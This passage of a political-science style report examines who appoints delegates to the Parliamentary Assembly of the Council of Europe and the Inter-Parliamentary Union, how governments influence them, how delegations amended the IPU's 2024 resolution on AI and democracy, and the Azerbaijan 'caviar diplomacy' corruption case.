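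It is less clear what the Assembly could do about a breach today. Its usual penalty was to suspend voting rights. When Ireland and Malta sent no women in 2004, the Assembly ratified their credentials but suspended their voting rights until they corrected this. It used or threatened the same penalty over missing women representatives against Montenegro, San Marino and Serbia in 2011, Iceland in 2013, Slovakia in 2017 and Andorra in 2018. The requirement has become stricter, but since June 2019 the rules have forbidden the Assembly to suspend anyone's right to vote or speak in a credentials case. It can still refuse the entire delegation, which the committee in 2004 thought would "go too far", or withdraw lesser rights.

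### The empty Polish seat

The most recent dispute over party representation was about one person. Poland has 24 places on its delegation, 18 of them for the lower house, the Sejm. According to PACE's *Challenge on procedural grounds of the still unratified credentials* (2026), the Sejm fills its places largely by custom. Its presidium divides them among the parties at the start of each term, in proportion to party size. An official asks the party leaders for names, and the speaker signs the list and sends it to Strasbourg.

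In January 2026 the speaker, Włodzimierz Czarzasty, who belongs to the governing majority, signed every nomination except one. Law and Justice, the largest opposition party, had named Michał Woś as a substitute. The Sejm had agreed in 2024 to let prosecutors pursue a criminal case against him, and in October 2025 a prosecutor decided to indict him. Czarzasty gave this as his reason for not signing, asked the party for another name, got no reply and left the place empty.

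Martin Graf, an Austrian member, challenged the credentials with the required support. He argued that the choice of delegates belonged to the political groups and that a speaker had no say in it. A text PACE had adopted only months before seemed to support his view. Vlasenko's draft in *Ensuring Parliamentary Assembly members can travel freely to carry out their work* (2025) said that party groups should in principle select their own delegates "without interference". The Assembly kept this principle in the final resolution of the same name (PACE, 2025), but added a sentence requiring the parliament to give the party and the Assembly reasons for any change to a delegation.

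That addition helped decide the Polish case. The rules committee found that Poland had complied because the speaker had given his reasons. Law and Justice still had six of the Sejm's places, and a seventh remained open to it. The committee warned that a decision by a speaker alone "has greater risks of arbitrariness" than one by the presidium. But a speaker can apparently still keep an opposition party's chosen delegate out of the Assembly by giving adequate reasons in a letter.

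The committee's opinion also lists six earlier disputes about parties or excluded politicians, from Armenia in 2010 to Spain and Moldova in 2020, none of which led to a refusal. Spain's delegation was accepted in January 2020 without a member of Vox, the third-largest party in the Spanish parliament, because Spain called the delegation provisional and had three places free. The toughest outcome was in 2016, when the committee proposed suspending the Moldovan delegation's votes if it had not added the missing party by April.

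Members also challenged Austria's credentials in January 2026. The committee dismissed the challenge because it did not rest on any of the permitted grounds, according to PACE's *Synopsis of the meetings held in Strasbourg from 26 to 29 January* (2026).

### Refusing a whole delegation

PACE has used its stronger power against Russia, Azerbaijan and Georgia in the past dozen years, and none of these cases ended well for it.

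After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights. Russia stopped submitting credentials from 2016 and stopped paying its contributions, and by the end of 2019 it would have owed about 90 million euros, according to Glas (2019), a scholar of European law. The Assembly first considered making sanctions harder to impose. In the report for that debate, *Strengthening the decision-making process of the Parliamentary Assembly concerning credentials and voting*, De Sutter (2018) proposed requiring a two-thirds majority for any decision against a delegation, but insisted that the Assembly should not rewrite its rules to solve a purely political problem. Members sent the proposal back to committee. In June 2019, they voted 118 to 62 to adopt the ban on suspending voting rights, and two days later they ratified Russia's credentials without any sanction.

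Glas suspected that money had a lot to do with it, and wondered whether the Assembly would have been firmer with a country that paid less. Azerbaijan pays much less, and in January 2024 the German member Frank Schwabe challenged its delegation. Armenpress' *Azerbaijan's delegation challenged at opening of PACE session* (2024) lists his grounds, including political prisoners, the violent displacement of people from Nagorno-Karabakh, and the Assembly's own rapporteurs being unable to visit. The Assembly refused the credentials by 76 votes to 10, with 4 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe refuses to ratify credentials* reported. This fits Glas's suspicion, but two cases five years apart prove little, and the Assembly had also had time to regret its leniency towards Russia.

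PACE's stated reasons included unfree elections and the weakness of the country's legislature "vis-à-vis the executive". In effect, it doubted that a delegation from such a parliament could represent anyone other than the government.

Azerbaijan's authorities responded by blacklisting members of the Assembly. According to Vlasenko, at least 77 members from at least 28 countries were listed for their votes or statements and faced sanctions such as a ban on entering Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan's parliament then sent no credentials for 2025, according to a note by PACE (2026).

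Georgia's case concerned a parliament made up almost entirely of the ruling party, Georgian Dream. Most opposition politicians elected in October 2024 had refused to take their seats because they considered the election rigged. Agence Europe's *Georgian delegation to Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe* (2025) noted that every delegate came from Georgian Dream. A challenge about party balance might well have failed, since the rules committee had held in a Moldovan case that a party which names no delegates has no grounds for complaint. Boriana Åberg of Sweden therefore challenged the delegation on substantive grounds and described Georgia's legislature as a "one-party parliament", as PACE (2025) reported.

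The Assembly accepted the delegation on the condition that Georgia announce new elections, and it suspended some of the members' rights. The Georgians withdrew the next day. OC Media's *Georgia suspends participation in Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly* attributed the decision to the Georgian government, while the later PACE note attributes it to the delegation itself. The distinction may not matter much, since one party controls both. PACE has since insisted that taking part is "not a choice, but an obligation", in the words of JAMnews' *PACE adopts new critical resolution on Georgia*, but it cannot force anyone to attend.

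The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Parliamentary credentials for Georgia and Azerbaijan should not be restored without conditions* points out that both countries are still full members of the Council of Europe. Their governments therefore keep their places in the Committee of Ministers, the Council's other main body. PACE can exclude the parliamentarians but not the ministers, even when it objects to the ministers' conduct.

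### Who signs the list at home

In Britain, the party whips put forward names for the delegation to PACE, and the prime minister announces the members in a written statement to Parliament. In November 2015 David Cameron's government left out three Conservatives who had served on the previous delegation, Christopher Chope, Cheryl Gillan and Edward Leigh. Two months earlier they had rebelled against the government's attempt to loosen the limits on its own campaigning in the last weeks before the referendum on leaving the European Union, and the government lost. The rebellion is an obvious possible reason for leaving them out, though this is hard to prove, and it took place at Westminster rather than at PACE in Strasbourg.

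The PACE rules would have been little help to them, because other Conservatives took the three places and the party's share stayed the same. The principle that party groups should choose without interference would not have helped either, because their own party leader was the one interfering. Leigh eventually returned to the Assembly. As the oldest member present, he opened the rules committee's meetings in January 2026, the week it dealt with the Austrian and Polish challenges.

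In the United States, more people share the choice. Congress has no IPU delegation, but a 1956 law governs its delegation to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly. The speaker of the House appoints half of the members. The vice president, who presides over the Senate, appoints the other half on the recommendation of both the majority and minority leaders, and the law caps the number of senators from any one party. A president who disliked a senator's views on AI would have no direct way to keep that senator off the delegation. The House half has weaker protection because the speaker normally leads the majority party.

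Who chooses Qatar's delegates to an IPU Assembly matters less, because they all come from the Shura Council, and the emir, who is head of state, now appoints all its members. Qataris elected two thirds of the council for the first time in October 2021, but a referendum in November 2024 abolished those elections.

Kenya, whose delegation to Kuala Lumpur wrote a report for its parliament, has gone furthest on paper towards letting voters remove delegates. Article 104 of its constitution gives voters the right to recall a member of parliament before the end of the term. In 2017, however, the High Court struck down central parts of the law meant to put this right into practice. Even if recall worked, it would be a clumsy way to punish a delegate for one vote abroad, because she would also lose her seat in parliament.

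A government can also choose other parties' delegates for them. After its armed conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, India sent seven groups of politicians from many parties to foreign capitals to explain its position. These were government missions rather than delegations to an assembly, but most of their members were parliamentarians. Congress, the largest opposition party, submitted four names. The government accepted one and added other Congress politicians the party had not proposed, including Shashi Tharoor, whom it chose to lead the group that went to Washington. The Trinamool Congress, another opposition party, objected when the government selected one of its members without asking, and got him replaced with its own nominee.

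The Indian groups were well balanced by party. But a government that selects opposition delegates can choose those who will say what it wants to hear, or those whose selection will embarrass their party. A delegate's party label shows which voters she answers to at home, but not who chose her for the delegation.

### Control without instructions

The free mandate forbids binding instructions, but a government or party leader who controls reappointment hardly needs them. If Ilse Varga, the imaginary delegate from a governing party, sat in PACE, her seat would expire every January. Suppose the chief whip draws up the list of delegates, and Varga has a 10% chance of being dropped in an ordinary year. Leaving aside age and elections, she can expect about nine more years on the delegation. If voting for the treaty clause raised the risk to 40% at the next renewal only, she could expect about six,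 even though nobody had told her how to vote.

PACE can only recommend a treaty, and her vote is one among many, so even a mild threat can outweigh the little her vote might achieve. At the IPU, the whip might not have to wait until January to replace a delegate, because a parliament may change its delegation between Assemblies, which are usually about six months apart.

The whip can also use the easier method of picking people who already agree with the leadership. The fact that governments seldom remove anyone is not reassuring, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out. A case like the British one of 2015 becomes visible only because the rebels misjudged the risk or accepted it.

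All this depends on who makes the appointments. Where each party fills its own places, as they are meant to under the Sejm's custom, an opposition delegate has to please her own party leader but can attack the government as much as she likes. She is no freer than Varga, but a different person controls her. A delegate who is about to retire, or who never much wanted the seat, is harder to control in this way.

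A parliament can also keep a delegate on the list but stop her from travelling. Vlasenko describes authorisations that come late or depend on the discretion of political authorities. The draft resolution asks parliaments to approve and pay for attendance at a whole year's foreseeable meetings in advance, and rejects lack of money as an excuse. It also lets the delegate decide what to do when a vote at home clashes with a meeting abroad, which party whips are unlikely to accept.

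Members of PACE have strong legal protection for what they say and how they vote there. No court may try them for it, even after they leave office, and neither the Assembly nor their own parliament can waive this immunity. It does not cover bribery, and it does not stop a party leader from nominating someone else to replace a delegate.

### Losing the seat at home

A delegate has to be a member of parliament, so whoever can take away her seat can also end her international role. This applies even to the IPU's president. Under Article 19 of the IPU statutes, a vice-president takes over if the president loses his or her national seat or if the president's parliament is suspended.

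In 2013 a Ukrainian court stripped Serhiy Vlasenko, who wrote the PACE report on free travel, of his seat in parliament. PACE later thought the decision may have been politically motivated. Andriy Shevchenko, a member of the same party and parliamentary group, took Vlasenko's place on the delegation. Some members of the Assembly challenged Shevchenko's credentials in protest, but the Assembly ratified them because party representation was unchanged.

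Such cases can go to the IPU's committee on the human rights of parliamentarians, which can visit countries and observe trials. One of its oldest cases concerns eleven Eritrean parliamentarians whom the authorities arrested in September 2001, after they publicly criticised the president. The authorities have never tried them, and their families have had no contact with them. The committee has also followed the prosecution of members of Türkiye's pro-Kurdish party, the HDP. The Turkish parliament lifted their immunity in 2016, and the police arrested the party's two leaders that November. One of them, Figen Yüksekdağ, lost her seat a few months later. The other, Selahattin Demirtaş, won a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights in 2020 that his detention had served to stifle pluralism.

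Few of the people in these cases were in trouble for anything they had done at an international assembly. But each arrest changes who can be sent to one, and the effect can be large. In November 2017 Cambodia's supreme court dissolved the main opposition party, and its 55 members of the National Assembly lost their seats. Most of the seats went to small parties that had won none, and the committee took up the former members' case. The ruling party won all 125 seats at the election the next year. Cambodia could then send the IPU a delegation that reflected the makeup of its National Assembly but included no opponents of the government.

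## Do delegates take their governments' positions?

A government that controls appointments has leverage over its delegates, but that control doesn't establish how they behave at the forum. They may follow the government's position, sincerely share it, oppose it, or not know that it exists. The IPU's 2024 resolution on AI and democracy can be used to check what delegates did, because the IPU published the text at three stages: the rapporteurs' draft in July, a list of amendments on 10 October, and the version the committee sent to the Assembly on 16 October.

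### From 19 paragraphs to 40

The rapporteurs, Michelle Rempel Garner and Neema Lugangira, wrote in the IPU's explanatory memorandum that they ran three online workshops between January and March 2024 to prepare. Speakers at the first included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned that AI could cause human extinction. Rempel Garner was then an opposition Conservative in Canada, while Lugangira belonged to Tanzania's ruling party. They did not sound much like government representatives when, in written advice to a UN body in March 2024, they complained that governments too often take part in international negotiations without properly consulting their legislatures.

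The IPU circulated their draft on 25 July. It had 19 short paragraphs, ten setting out facts and worries in a preamble and nine requesting action. According to the IPU's record of the Assembly, 26 parliaments proposed 194 amendments, and the Forum of Women Parliamentarians, which brings together women delegates from all countries, proposed three more. On 16 October the rapporteurs presented a revised draft of 40 paragraphs, and the committee adopted it by acclamation, without counting votes.

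Only 23 of the 129 delegations that came to Geneva had submitted amendments. The parliaments of Indonesia, Nicaragua and Pakistan also submitted some but are not on the list of participants. Nicaragua's parliament submitted 15 amendments, and none of its members attended, though they could perhaps have followed parts of the meeting online.

The table compares the IPU's list of amendments with the text the IPU put before the Assembly. The convention in the sixth row, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI.

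| Delegation | Proposal | Result in October |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Express concern about sanctions on supplies of AI systems and equipment | Rejected |
| Russia | Delete the call for tools that show where online content comes from | Rejected; the call became broader |
| Iran | Express concern about "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain | Rejected |
| Nicaragua | Add respect for state sovereignty | Accepted in part, in two places |
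| India | Replace alarm at technology companies' lobbying with a call for companies to collaborate | Rejected; the alarm became stronger |
| Germany, France, Lithuania, Romania | Recall or welcome the Council of Europe's AI convention | Rejected |
| Germany | Oppose the "decoupling" of data sets and AI models into separate national systems | Accepted almost word for word |
| China | Open with international law, the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Accepted word for word |

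The proposals that most divided governments tended to fail, whichever side they came from. Delegates from sanctioned countries did not get their paragraph on sanctions into the text, and the four European delegations did not get their treaty mentioned. One phrase in the text may still come from the treaty, which commits its parties to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures. A successful Swiss amendment asked parliaments to "adopt or maintain" strong legal frameworks, and a Swiss diplomat had chaired the treaty negotiations. The phrase is common in treaties, however, so this could be a coincidence.

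Governments such as Russia's have long wanted states to govern digital technology, while Western governments prefer a "multi-stakeholder" approach that includes companies, researchers and civil society. Delegates from either side could truthfully report success at home, because one paragraph of the October text recognises national sovereignty in any initiative to regulate AI and the next says that international initiatives should be multi-stakeholder.

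India proposed replacing "alarmed" with "noting" in the July draft's statement that AI had already had considerable effects on democracy, and the committee agreed. The committee did not accept India's position on technology companies. It kept the rapporteurs' expression of alarm there and added a phrase proposed by Germany about control over training data and a list of abuses proposed by Thailand, including the manipulation of personal data.

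Less prominent proposals were often the most successful. Bahrain got three paragraphs on research, corporate transparency and cybersecurity into the text word for word. Romania got two paragraphs in unchanged, along with parts of several others. South Sudan, whose parliament is unelected, got the text to include a request that parliaments help make citizens aware of how AI affects democracy.

Some of the wording that was dropped or rejected would have made the resolution stronger. The rapporteurs had wanted parliaments to develop strong legal frameworks "quickly", but that word was removed. France unsuccessfully proposed a warning against the use of AI for repression and a recommendation to set up regulators. Finland's proposal that officials supervise, and take responsibility for, the AI systems that public authorities use also failed. Sweden asked for research free from "political or commercial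 interests or biases", and the committee accepted the paragraph without those words.

But the committee also kept a Thai paragraph against using AI for "unwarranted political surveillance". This is harder to explain if delegates protect their governments. China, Iran and Russia all had delegations in Geneva, and all three governments watch their political opponents closely. Their delegates may have relied on the word "unwarranted", since a government can always claim that its own surveillance is justified.

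Three passages on violence against women, including deepfakes that drive women out of politics, do not resemble any of the 26 delegations' amendments. They probably came from the three amendments submitted by the Forum of Women Parliamentarians. If so, a group drawn from many countries had a better success rate than almost any national delegation.

No delegation proposed anything about losing control of advanced AI or limiting its development, even though Bengio had spoken at the first workshop. The closest proposal was a Thai request for adequate human oversight of automated decisions, which failed. The amendments are therefore evidence of how delegates handle sanctions, sovereignty and technology companies, but they provide very little evidence of how delegates would treat a frontier AI treaty that their own ministry opposed.

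### Which governments would have recognised their own positions?

Iran's amendment is the clearest case of a delegation using official language, but the language came from China's government. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles published in October 2023, opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Iran's delegation used almost exactly the same sentence a year later. China's own delegation proposed only two mild amendments and did not mention sanctions. Iran's government has condemned sanctions for decades, so the amendment certainly expressed its position.

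The Russian paragraph also agrees with official policy. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the Russian government calls such measures illegal. It is harder to tell whose position the proposal to delete the paragraph on provenance tools reflects. The list of amendments includes no reasons, so a ministry may have wanted the deletion, or one delegate may have disliked the idea.

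The Nicaraguan parliament's amendments on sovereignty repeated a position that its government had defended at the UN three weeks earlier. On 22 September 2024, the General Assembly was about to adopt the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement with an annex on digital technology. Russia proposed adding that the UN must not intervene in a state's domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved not to take up the proposal, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7. Nicaragua, Russia and Iran were among the seven governments that voted against the motion.

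European delegations could be just as close to their governments. Lithuania's delegation submitted one amendment, to say that the Council of Europe's convention could become "the global standard". Lithuania's government chaired the Council's Committee of Ministers at the time and had hosted the convention's opening for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The EU, whose members include Germany, France, Lithuania and Romania, signed it that day.

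The German delegation's paragraph on decoupling matches its government's position less closely. The government's 2023 strategy on China rejected decoupling and aimed instead to reduce dependence on China. But it dealt mainly with trade and supply chains, while the delegation wrote about data sets, censorship and the "walling in" of AI systems. The delegates may have used a familiar government term to describe a concern of their own.

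The German and French delegations also seemed to depart from their governments' positions, but this is limited evidence of independence. In November 2023 the two governments, with Italy's, opposed binding rules in the EU's AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which many other AI products are built, and preferred codes of conduct. Less than a year later, the German delegation wanted stronger criticism of big technology companies, and the French delegation wanted regulators to supervise the development of AI. But both governments had accepted the AI Act by then. They had also opposed the binding rules mainly to protect young European firms, whereas most big technology companies are American.

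The evidence from India is mixed. Its government told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI, and gentler language about companies would suit that policy. But the Indian delegation also proposed that parliaments "show urgency" in developing strong legal frameworks. By September 2024 Prime Minister Narendra Modi was asking the UN for balanced global regulation of technology, so the delegation may have been following the government's newer policy. Om Birla, the speaker of the lower house and a member of Modi's party, led the delegation.

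On war, the delegations at the same Assembly acted much more like states. Israel's delegation asked for an emergency debate to condemn Iran's missile attacks, and Iran's asked for one on Gaza and Lebanon. Both then withdrew their requests. The delegation of the Democratic Republic of the Congo wanted to discuss the fighting in the east of its own country. The parliament of a country in armed conflict would probably propose such debates whoever its delegates were.

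### How much does a match prove?

A delegate's agreement with her government is weak evidence that she was instructed. Suppose that a delegate who takes orders proposes what her government wants 95% of the time, and that an independent delegate from the governing party does so 80% of the time because she joined the party for its policies. An observer who considers the two equally likely should raise the probability that she takes orders from 50% to only 54% after seeing one proposal that matches the government's position. A mismatch would be more informative, lowering the probability from 50% to 20%.

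The figures are invented, but the problem applies to every governing-party delegate in the IPU. It is smaller for opposition delegates, because they have less reason to agree with the government's position when they repeat it. The IPU's list names only the country behind each amendment. Any delegate may submit an amendment under the Assembly's rules, so one marked "France" could come from the whole delegation, its chair or a single senator. PACE requires at least five members to sponsor an amendment and publishes their names, so readers can check whether the sponsors share a party or a country.

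A delegate who agrees with the government may also agree with the public. An Iranian programmer who detests the regime may still want sanctions on AI technology lifted, since they keep her from buying chips and using American services. An Iranian delegate who called for this would be saying roughly what she thinks, even though she had no fair chance to elect his parliament. That wouldn't make him accountable to her, and he might well misrepresent her on surveillance. Lithuanian voters who knew that a treaty was signed in Vilnius may likewise have been pleased.

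Shared wording is better evidence of contact with officials than a shared opinion is, because two people can easily reach the same opinion without writing the same sentence. But it isn't proof, since delegates and their staff also look for usable language in UN resolutions and government statements. India's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI comes from the title of a UN resolution of March 2024, which Romania and Thailand cited. Nicaragua submitted 15 amendments for a meeting it did not attend, which suggests that someone at home drafted them, but that person could have worked for the parliament or the government. The distinction may not matter much in a country where one party controls both.

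The ministry and the public disagreed on the treaty clause in Ilse Varga's case, so the clause can be used to test whom a delegate represents. The 2024 resolution offers no similar test. Some British lawmakers took a position their government had not accepted when they signed ControlAI's call for binding rules on superintelligence, but they signed as individuals.

### What a unanimous vote leaves out

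The IPU's rules made it fairly easy to adopt the resolution unanimously, because the Assembly votes on a committee's text without debating the substance. A delegation's doubts don't show in the result unless it openly opposes, on the last day, a text that everyone else has accepted.

Russia could have tried to bring the paragraph on sanctions back to the full Assembly. A delegation may do this with an amendment that it submitted on time and the committee rejected. Any opposition would then have led to a roll call, which would have shown the public which delegations wanted the paragraph. The proceedings print a roll call only for the choice of the emergency debate. Russia had just lost a vote at the UN by 143 to 7, so its delegates may have preferred to lose in committee, where the votes weren't counted.

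Canada's parliamentarians also had an interest in a smooth result. The Canadian Group of the IPU (2024) announced afterwards that it had led the efforts behind the resolution, a fair claim since one of its members was a rapporteur. The prospect of such credit is one reason the people in charge of a text work hard to remove anything that might provoke a vote.

Even when a delegate objects in public, the published record may not identify them. In the Assembly's debate on its emergency resolution that October, one delegate said that his delegation could not support the text as it stood. The published summary leaves out his name and country. It lists the five countries whose delegates spoke, but voters can only guess which of them objected.

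Delegations can show internal disagreement by splitting their votes. If Denmark's governing and opposition delegates disagreed about a treaty on frontier AI, they could cast seven of their 12 votes in favour and five against. Article 15.3 of the statutes allows this but doesn't set a formula for dividing the votes, so the delegates would have to negotiate the numbers.

When a delegation splits its vote, as China's did in Istanbul, voters can see from the IPU's roll-call tables that someone dissented but not who, because the tables list countries instead of people. There was no count on the AI resolution because nobody asked for one.

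### Half a million votes in Strasbourg

Better statistics come from PACE, which has recorded its members' votes electronically since 2007 and publishes them by name. The broadest study is *Undermining liberal international organizations from within* (2024), by the political scientists Lipps and Jacob. It covers about 500,000 individual votes that 1,987 parliamentarians from 278 national parties cast in 5,554 roll calls from 2007 to 2021.

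Lipps and Jacob studied who votes against liberal democratic principles such as judicial independence, press freedom and minority rights. They used expert ratings to classify both parties and countries as liberal or illiberal. An illiberal party is one that attacks its opponents' legitimacy, rejects pluralism or tolerates political violence. Germany's AfD counts as an illiberal party in a liberal country, United Russia as an illiberal party in an illiberal country, and Poland's Civic Platform as a liberal party in a country that fell short of the liberal threshold. They also recorded whether each party was in government at home.

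Final texts were easy to classify because human coders judged all but four of them to be liberal. Amendments were harder because some would weaken a text. Two coders labelled 346 amendments, and a machine-learning model trained on these labels classified the rest. The statistical model then compared delegates, allowing for differences between countries, parties, individuals and texts, as well as each party's economic and cultural views and its size at home.

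The units of the estimates are hard to interpret directly, so the table below converts them to percentages. The percentages for opposition delegates are only illustrative starting points. The other figures show roughly where the same kind of delegate would be if her party were in government.

| Kind of party | Votes against a final text (opposition: 10%) | Votes against a liberal amendment (opposition: 40%) | Votes for an illiberal amendment (opposition: 20%) |
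|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal party, illiberal country | 11% | 62% | 8% |
| Illiberal party, liberal country | 12% | 10% | 41% |
| Liberal party, illiberal country | 11% | 44% | 21% |
| Liberal party, liberal country | 8% | 42% | 18% |

Being in government made very little difference to how parties voted on final texts. For illiberal parties in illiberal countries, the estimated effect was 0.048 (standard error 0.077), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lipps and Jacob had expected illiberal parties to vote more moderately when in government, but they did not find this on final texts. A party's outlook mattered far more. For a party two standard deviations more supportive of women's equality at work, the same 10% chance of voting against a final text would fall to about 2%.

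Governing-party and opposition delegates differed widely in their votes on amendments, but only among illiberal parties. In illiberal countries, governing-party delegates were more likely than opposition delegates to vote against liberal amendments and less likely to support illiberal ones. This would make sense if they were protecting their government by keeping awkward demands out of the text without appearing to attack human rights openly, and then voting much as the opposition did in the final vote. In liberal countries the pattern was reversed, which is harder to explain. That finding also rests on a small group, since illiberal parties from liberal countries cast less than 10% of the votes.

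For liberal parties, being in government barely mattered at any stage. This counts against the idea that governing-party delegates simply speak for their governments while opposition delegates speak freely, because the two groups should then vote differently much more often.

The result is compatible with considerable deference to governments, because Lipps and Jacob did not measure what each government wanted. If a Danish minister's party colleague and a Danish opposition member both vote for a resolution on press freedom, they may be agreeing with the Danish government, or they may be following their consciences. The data can show that two delegates vote alike, but a researcher would need the government's position on each text to tell whether they were voting with it. The study also covers only people already chosen for a delegation, so it cannot show how other members of parliament would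 have voted.

### Country, party or conscience?

A 2013 vote in PACE shows how party ties can cross borders. The Assembly was considering whether to place Hungary under a monitoring procedure, partly because of threats to media freedom. Conservative members from several Western European countries proposed an amendment deleting the call for monitoring, which passed by 135 votes to 88, with 6 abstentions. Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, then belonged to the same centre-right family as many of these members. They seem to have been helping a political ally rather than obeying their own foreign ministries, but we can't tell from a single vote how common this is.

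Russia offers a larger test because it divided countries as well as parties. In *Voting with Putin* (2025), Jana Lipps and Erik Voeten studied 1,140 PACE resolutions and amendments about Russia from 2007 to 2021. These decided how severely to criticise Russia, or whether to suspend or readmit its delegation, according to Good Authority's *Why Europeans are worried about appeasing Putin, again* (2025).

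Nationality mattered most for delegates from countries with the closest ties to Russia or the greatest fear of it. In an interview about the study, *Five Questions on How the Council of Europe Deals with Putin*, Lipps (2026) described the delegations of Armenia, Azerbaijan and Serbia as the core of the pro-Russian side, and those of Ukraine, Poland, Georgia and the Baltic states as its firmest opponents. Within both groups, the parties differed comparatively little. Estonian delegates and their voters worried about Russia without needing instructions from the foreign ministry, so national unity of this kind can be good representation. It is much less reassuring in Azerbaijan, given the state of the country's elections.

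In Western Europe, countries' positions depended mostly on their energy trade with Russia. Parties within a country were also much further apart, so nationality predicted a French or German delegate's vote less well than a Polish delegate's. Far-left and far-right parties were generally the most favourable to Russia, while liberals and newer left-wing parties were the most opposed. Social democrats and the centre-right were divided. According to Good Authority, social democrats in particular often voted to accommodate Russia.

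The study also found differences within parties, which neither a party line nor a national one can explain. Lipps and Voeten compared members of the same national party. *Why Gender and LGBT Views Split European Parties Over Support for Putin* reports their finding that women and members who expressed support for LGBT rights were less likely than their party colleagues to vote in Russia's favour. The gender gap appeared only after Vladimir Putin began, around 2012, to present Russia as a defender of traditional family values, and only in culturally liberal parties.

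Lipps called the gender effect statistically significant but modest. Women are also more likely to join liberal parties, so the comparison within parties is important. In the delegations of former communist countries allied with Russia, women who supported LGBT rights formed an important opposition to Russian positions. Some of them were presumably voting against their own state's policy, in recorded votes, on a subject important to that state.

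Country, party and personal conviction affect votes in PACE, and how much each matters depends on the subject. Belonging to a governing party has little independent effect on final votes, but it can matter a lot for amendments when the party is illiberal. Opposition to liberal texts has also become more common. At least a tenth of voting members opposed the majority in about half of the roll calls between 2007 and 2012, and in 70% of them in 2021.

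It is uncertain how far this applies to the IPU. Its members have formed six geopolitical groups of whole parliaments, such as the African Group and the Arab Group, rather than political groups like PACE's. A delegate therefore has fewer chances to discover that she agrees more with a foreign party than with her own government. The IPU also has many more members from authoritarian states than PACE, and dissent is riskier in those states.

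If votes on frontier AI followed the pattern of the votes on Russia, delegations from countries with a lot at stake would each vote as a bloc, and other delegations would divide by party. The countries with a lot at stake might include those that host leading AI companies or hope to attract their data centres. This is a guess based on votes on a different subject in a different assembly. Testing it would require a contested roll-call vote on a proposal such as a treaty to limit frontier AI, with each delegate's name, vote and government's position published.

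## What influence do host states, companies and campaign groups have?

A delegate who votes against her own ministry may still be speaking for someone other than the public. Foreign governments, companies and campaigners also want her vote, and they can influence her without controlling her seat. A host state can pay for her trip, a company can sponsor the group that invites her, and a campaigner can brief her or give her a finished amendment. The forum's secretariat often writes the paper from which she learns the subject. Most of this is legal, and some of it is badly needed, because many members of parliament have no staff who understand frontier AI.

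The best-documented abuse of these channels, which did not concern AI, took place in the early 2010s, when politicians and lobbyists working for Azerbaijan used former colleagues, free trips and money to soften PACE's criticism of the country.

### How Azerbaijan won a vote

In 2012 the European Stability Initiative, a think tank in Berlin, called these methods "caviar diplomacy". PACE ordered an outside inquiry only in 2017, after Italian prosecutors had opened a case against one of its former members. All three investigators of the Independent Investigation Body (2018) were former judges, two of them from the European Court of Human Rights. They could not make anyone testify, and several of the main suspects never did.

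The central episode concerned a report on political prisoners in Azerbaijan by Christoph Strässer, a German Social Democrat whom Azerbaijan refused a visa. The Assembly rejected his draft in January 2013 by 125 votes to 79, with 20 abstentions. At the time, Luca Volontè, an Italian, chaired PACE's centre-right group, the European People's Party (EPP). Emails and bank records from the Italian case show his dealings with Elkhan Suleymanov, an Azerbaijani member of PACE, and Muslum Mammadov, then a lobbyist for Azerbaijan.

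| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2012 | Volontè advises Mammadov on how to put "friends" in the right positions and undermine the Strässer report |
| 17 December 2012 | Volontè receives the first payments from Azerbaijan, through British shell companies |
| 27 December 2012 | Another payment |
| 23 January 2013 | The Assembly rejects the report |
| 29 January 2013 | Volontè emails Suleymanov to ask whether he has forgotten him after his victory |
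| 19 March 2013 | Another payment |
| July 2013 to December 2014 | Eighteen more payments |

Italian prosecutors suspected Volontè of accepting more than €2 million. He said on Italian television that he had a ten-year consultancy contract worth €1 million a year. The bank paperwork listed the contract's subject as "agricultural issues", which he attributed to a misunderstanding with his accountant. Because the trial was still pending, the investigators concluded only that there were "substantial grounds" to believe that the three men had engaged in corrupt activity.

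The report would have passed if 24 of its 125 opponents had changed sides. Paying that many members individually would be expensive and hard to hide, whereas a group chairman can move dozens of votes by recommending a position. Several witnesses described the vote as one on party lines, and the French member Thierry Mariani told the investigators that he had simply followed the EPP. That explanation was convenient for him, because the investigators also counted him among Azerbaijan's supporters, but it was probably true of many others. In roll-call data like Lipps and Jacob's, such votes look like party loyalty even if someone paid the person who set the party's line.

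The money doesn't explain the whole result. The investigators found that both sides had lobbied hard, and that before finishing his report, Strässer had taken part in activities that made him look biased. Members who already distrusted him may not have needed persuading.

Azerbaijan's supporters also tried to influence the people who write reports. Pedro Agramunt of Spain, a rapporteur on the country, showed a draft to Samad Seyidov, an Azerbaijani delegate, and took instructions from him. He also intervened to soften criticism in drafts by PACE's staff. Agramunt later led the EPP group and then became president of the Assembly. A Ukrainian member, Volodymyr Ariev, testified that the head of the Azerbaijani state oil company's Ukrainian branch had offered him "any assistance needed" if he backed Agramunt for the group's leadership.

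The caviar itself seems to have had very little influence. Witnesses recalled sharing such gifts with colleagues or throwing them away, and the investigators found no sign that gifts had changed anyone's conduct. They also could not substantiate stories about envelopes of cash in the building.

Former members were more useful as lobbyists because PACE gave them honorary status, with a badge that let them into its building in Strasbourg. Jaakko Laakso of Finland used his badge 79 times in 2015 and 2016, and several witnesses said he came to lobby for Azerbaijan. Eduard Lintner of Germany received about €800,000 from Azerbaijan between 2012 and 2014, through the same shell companies that paid Volontè. Göran Lindblad of Sweden told the investigators that a lobbying organisation had hired him in 2010 because he had supported Azerbaijan's position on Nagorno-Karabakh while in PACE. The woman who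 recruited him had once been a temporary secretary to a PACE committee. He said he was asked only to argue Azerbaijan's case, not to offer bribes.

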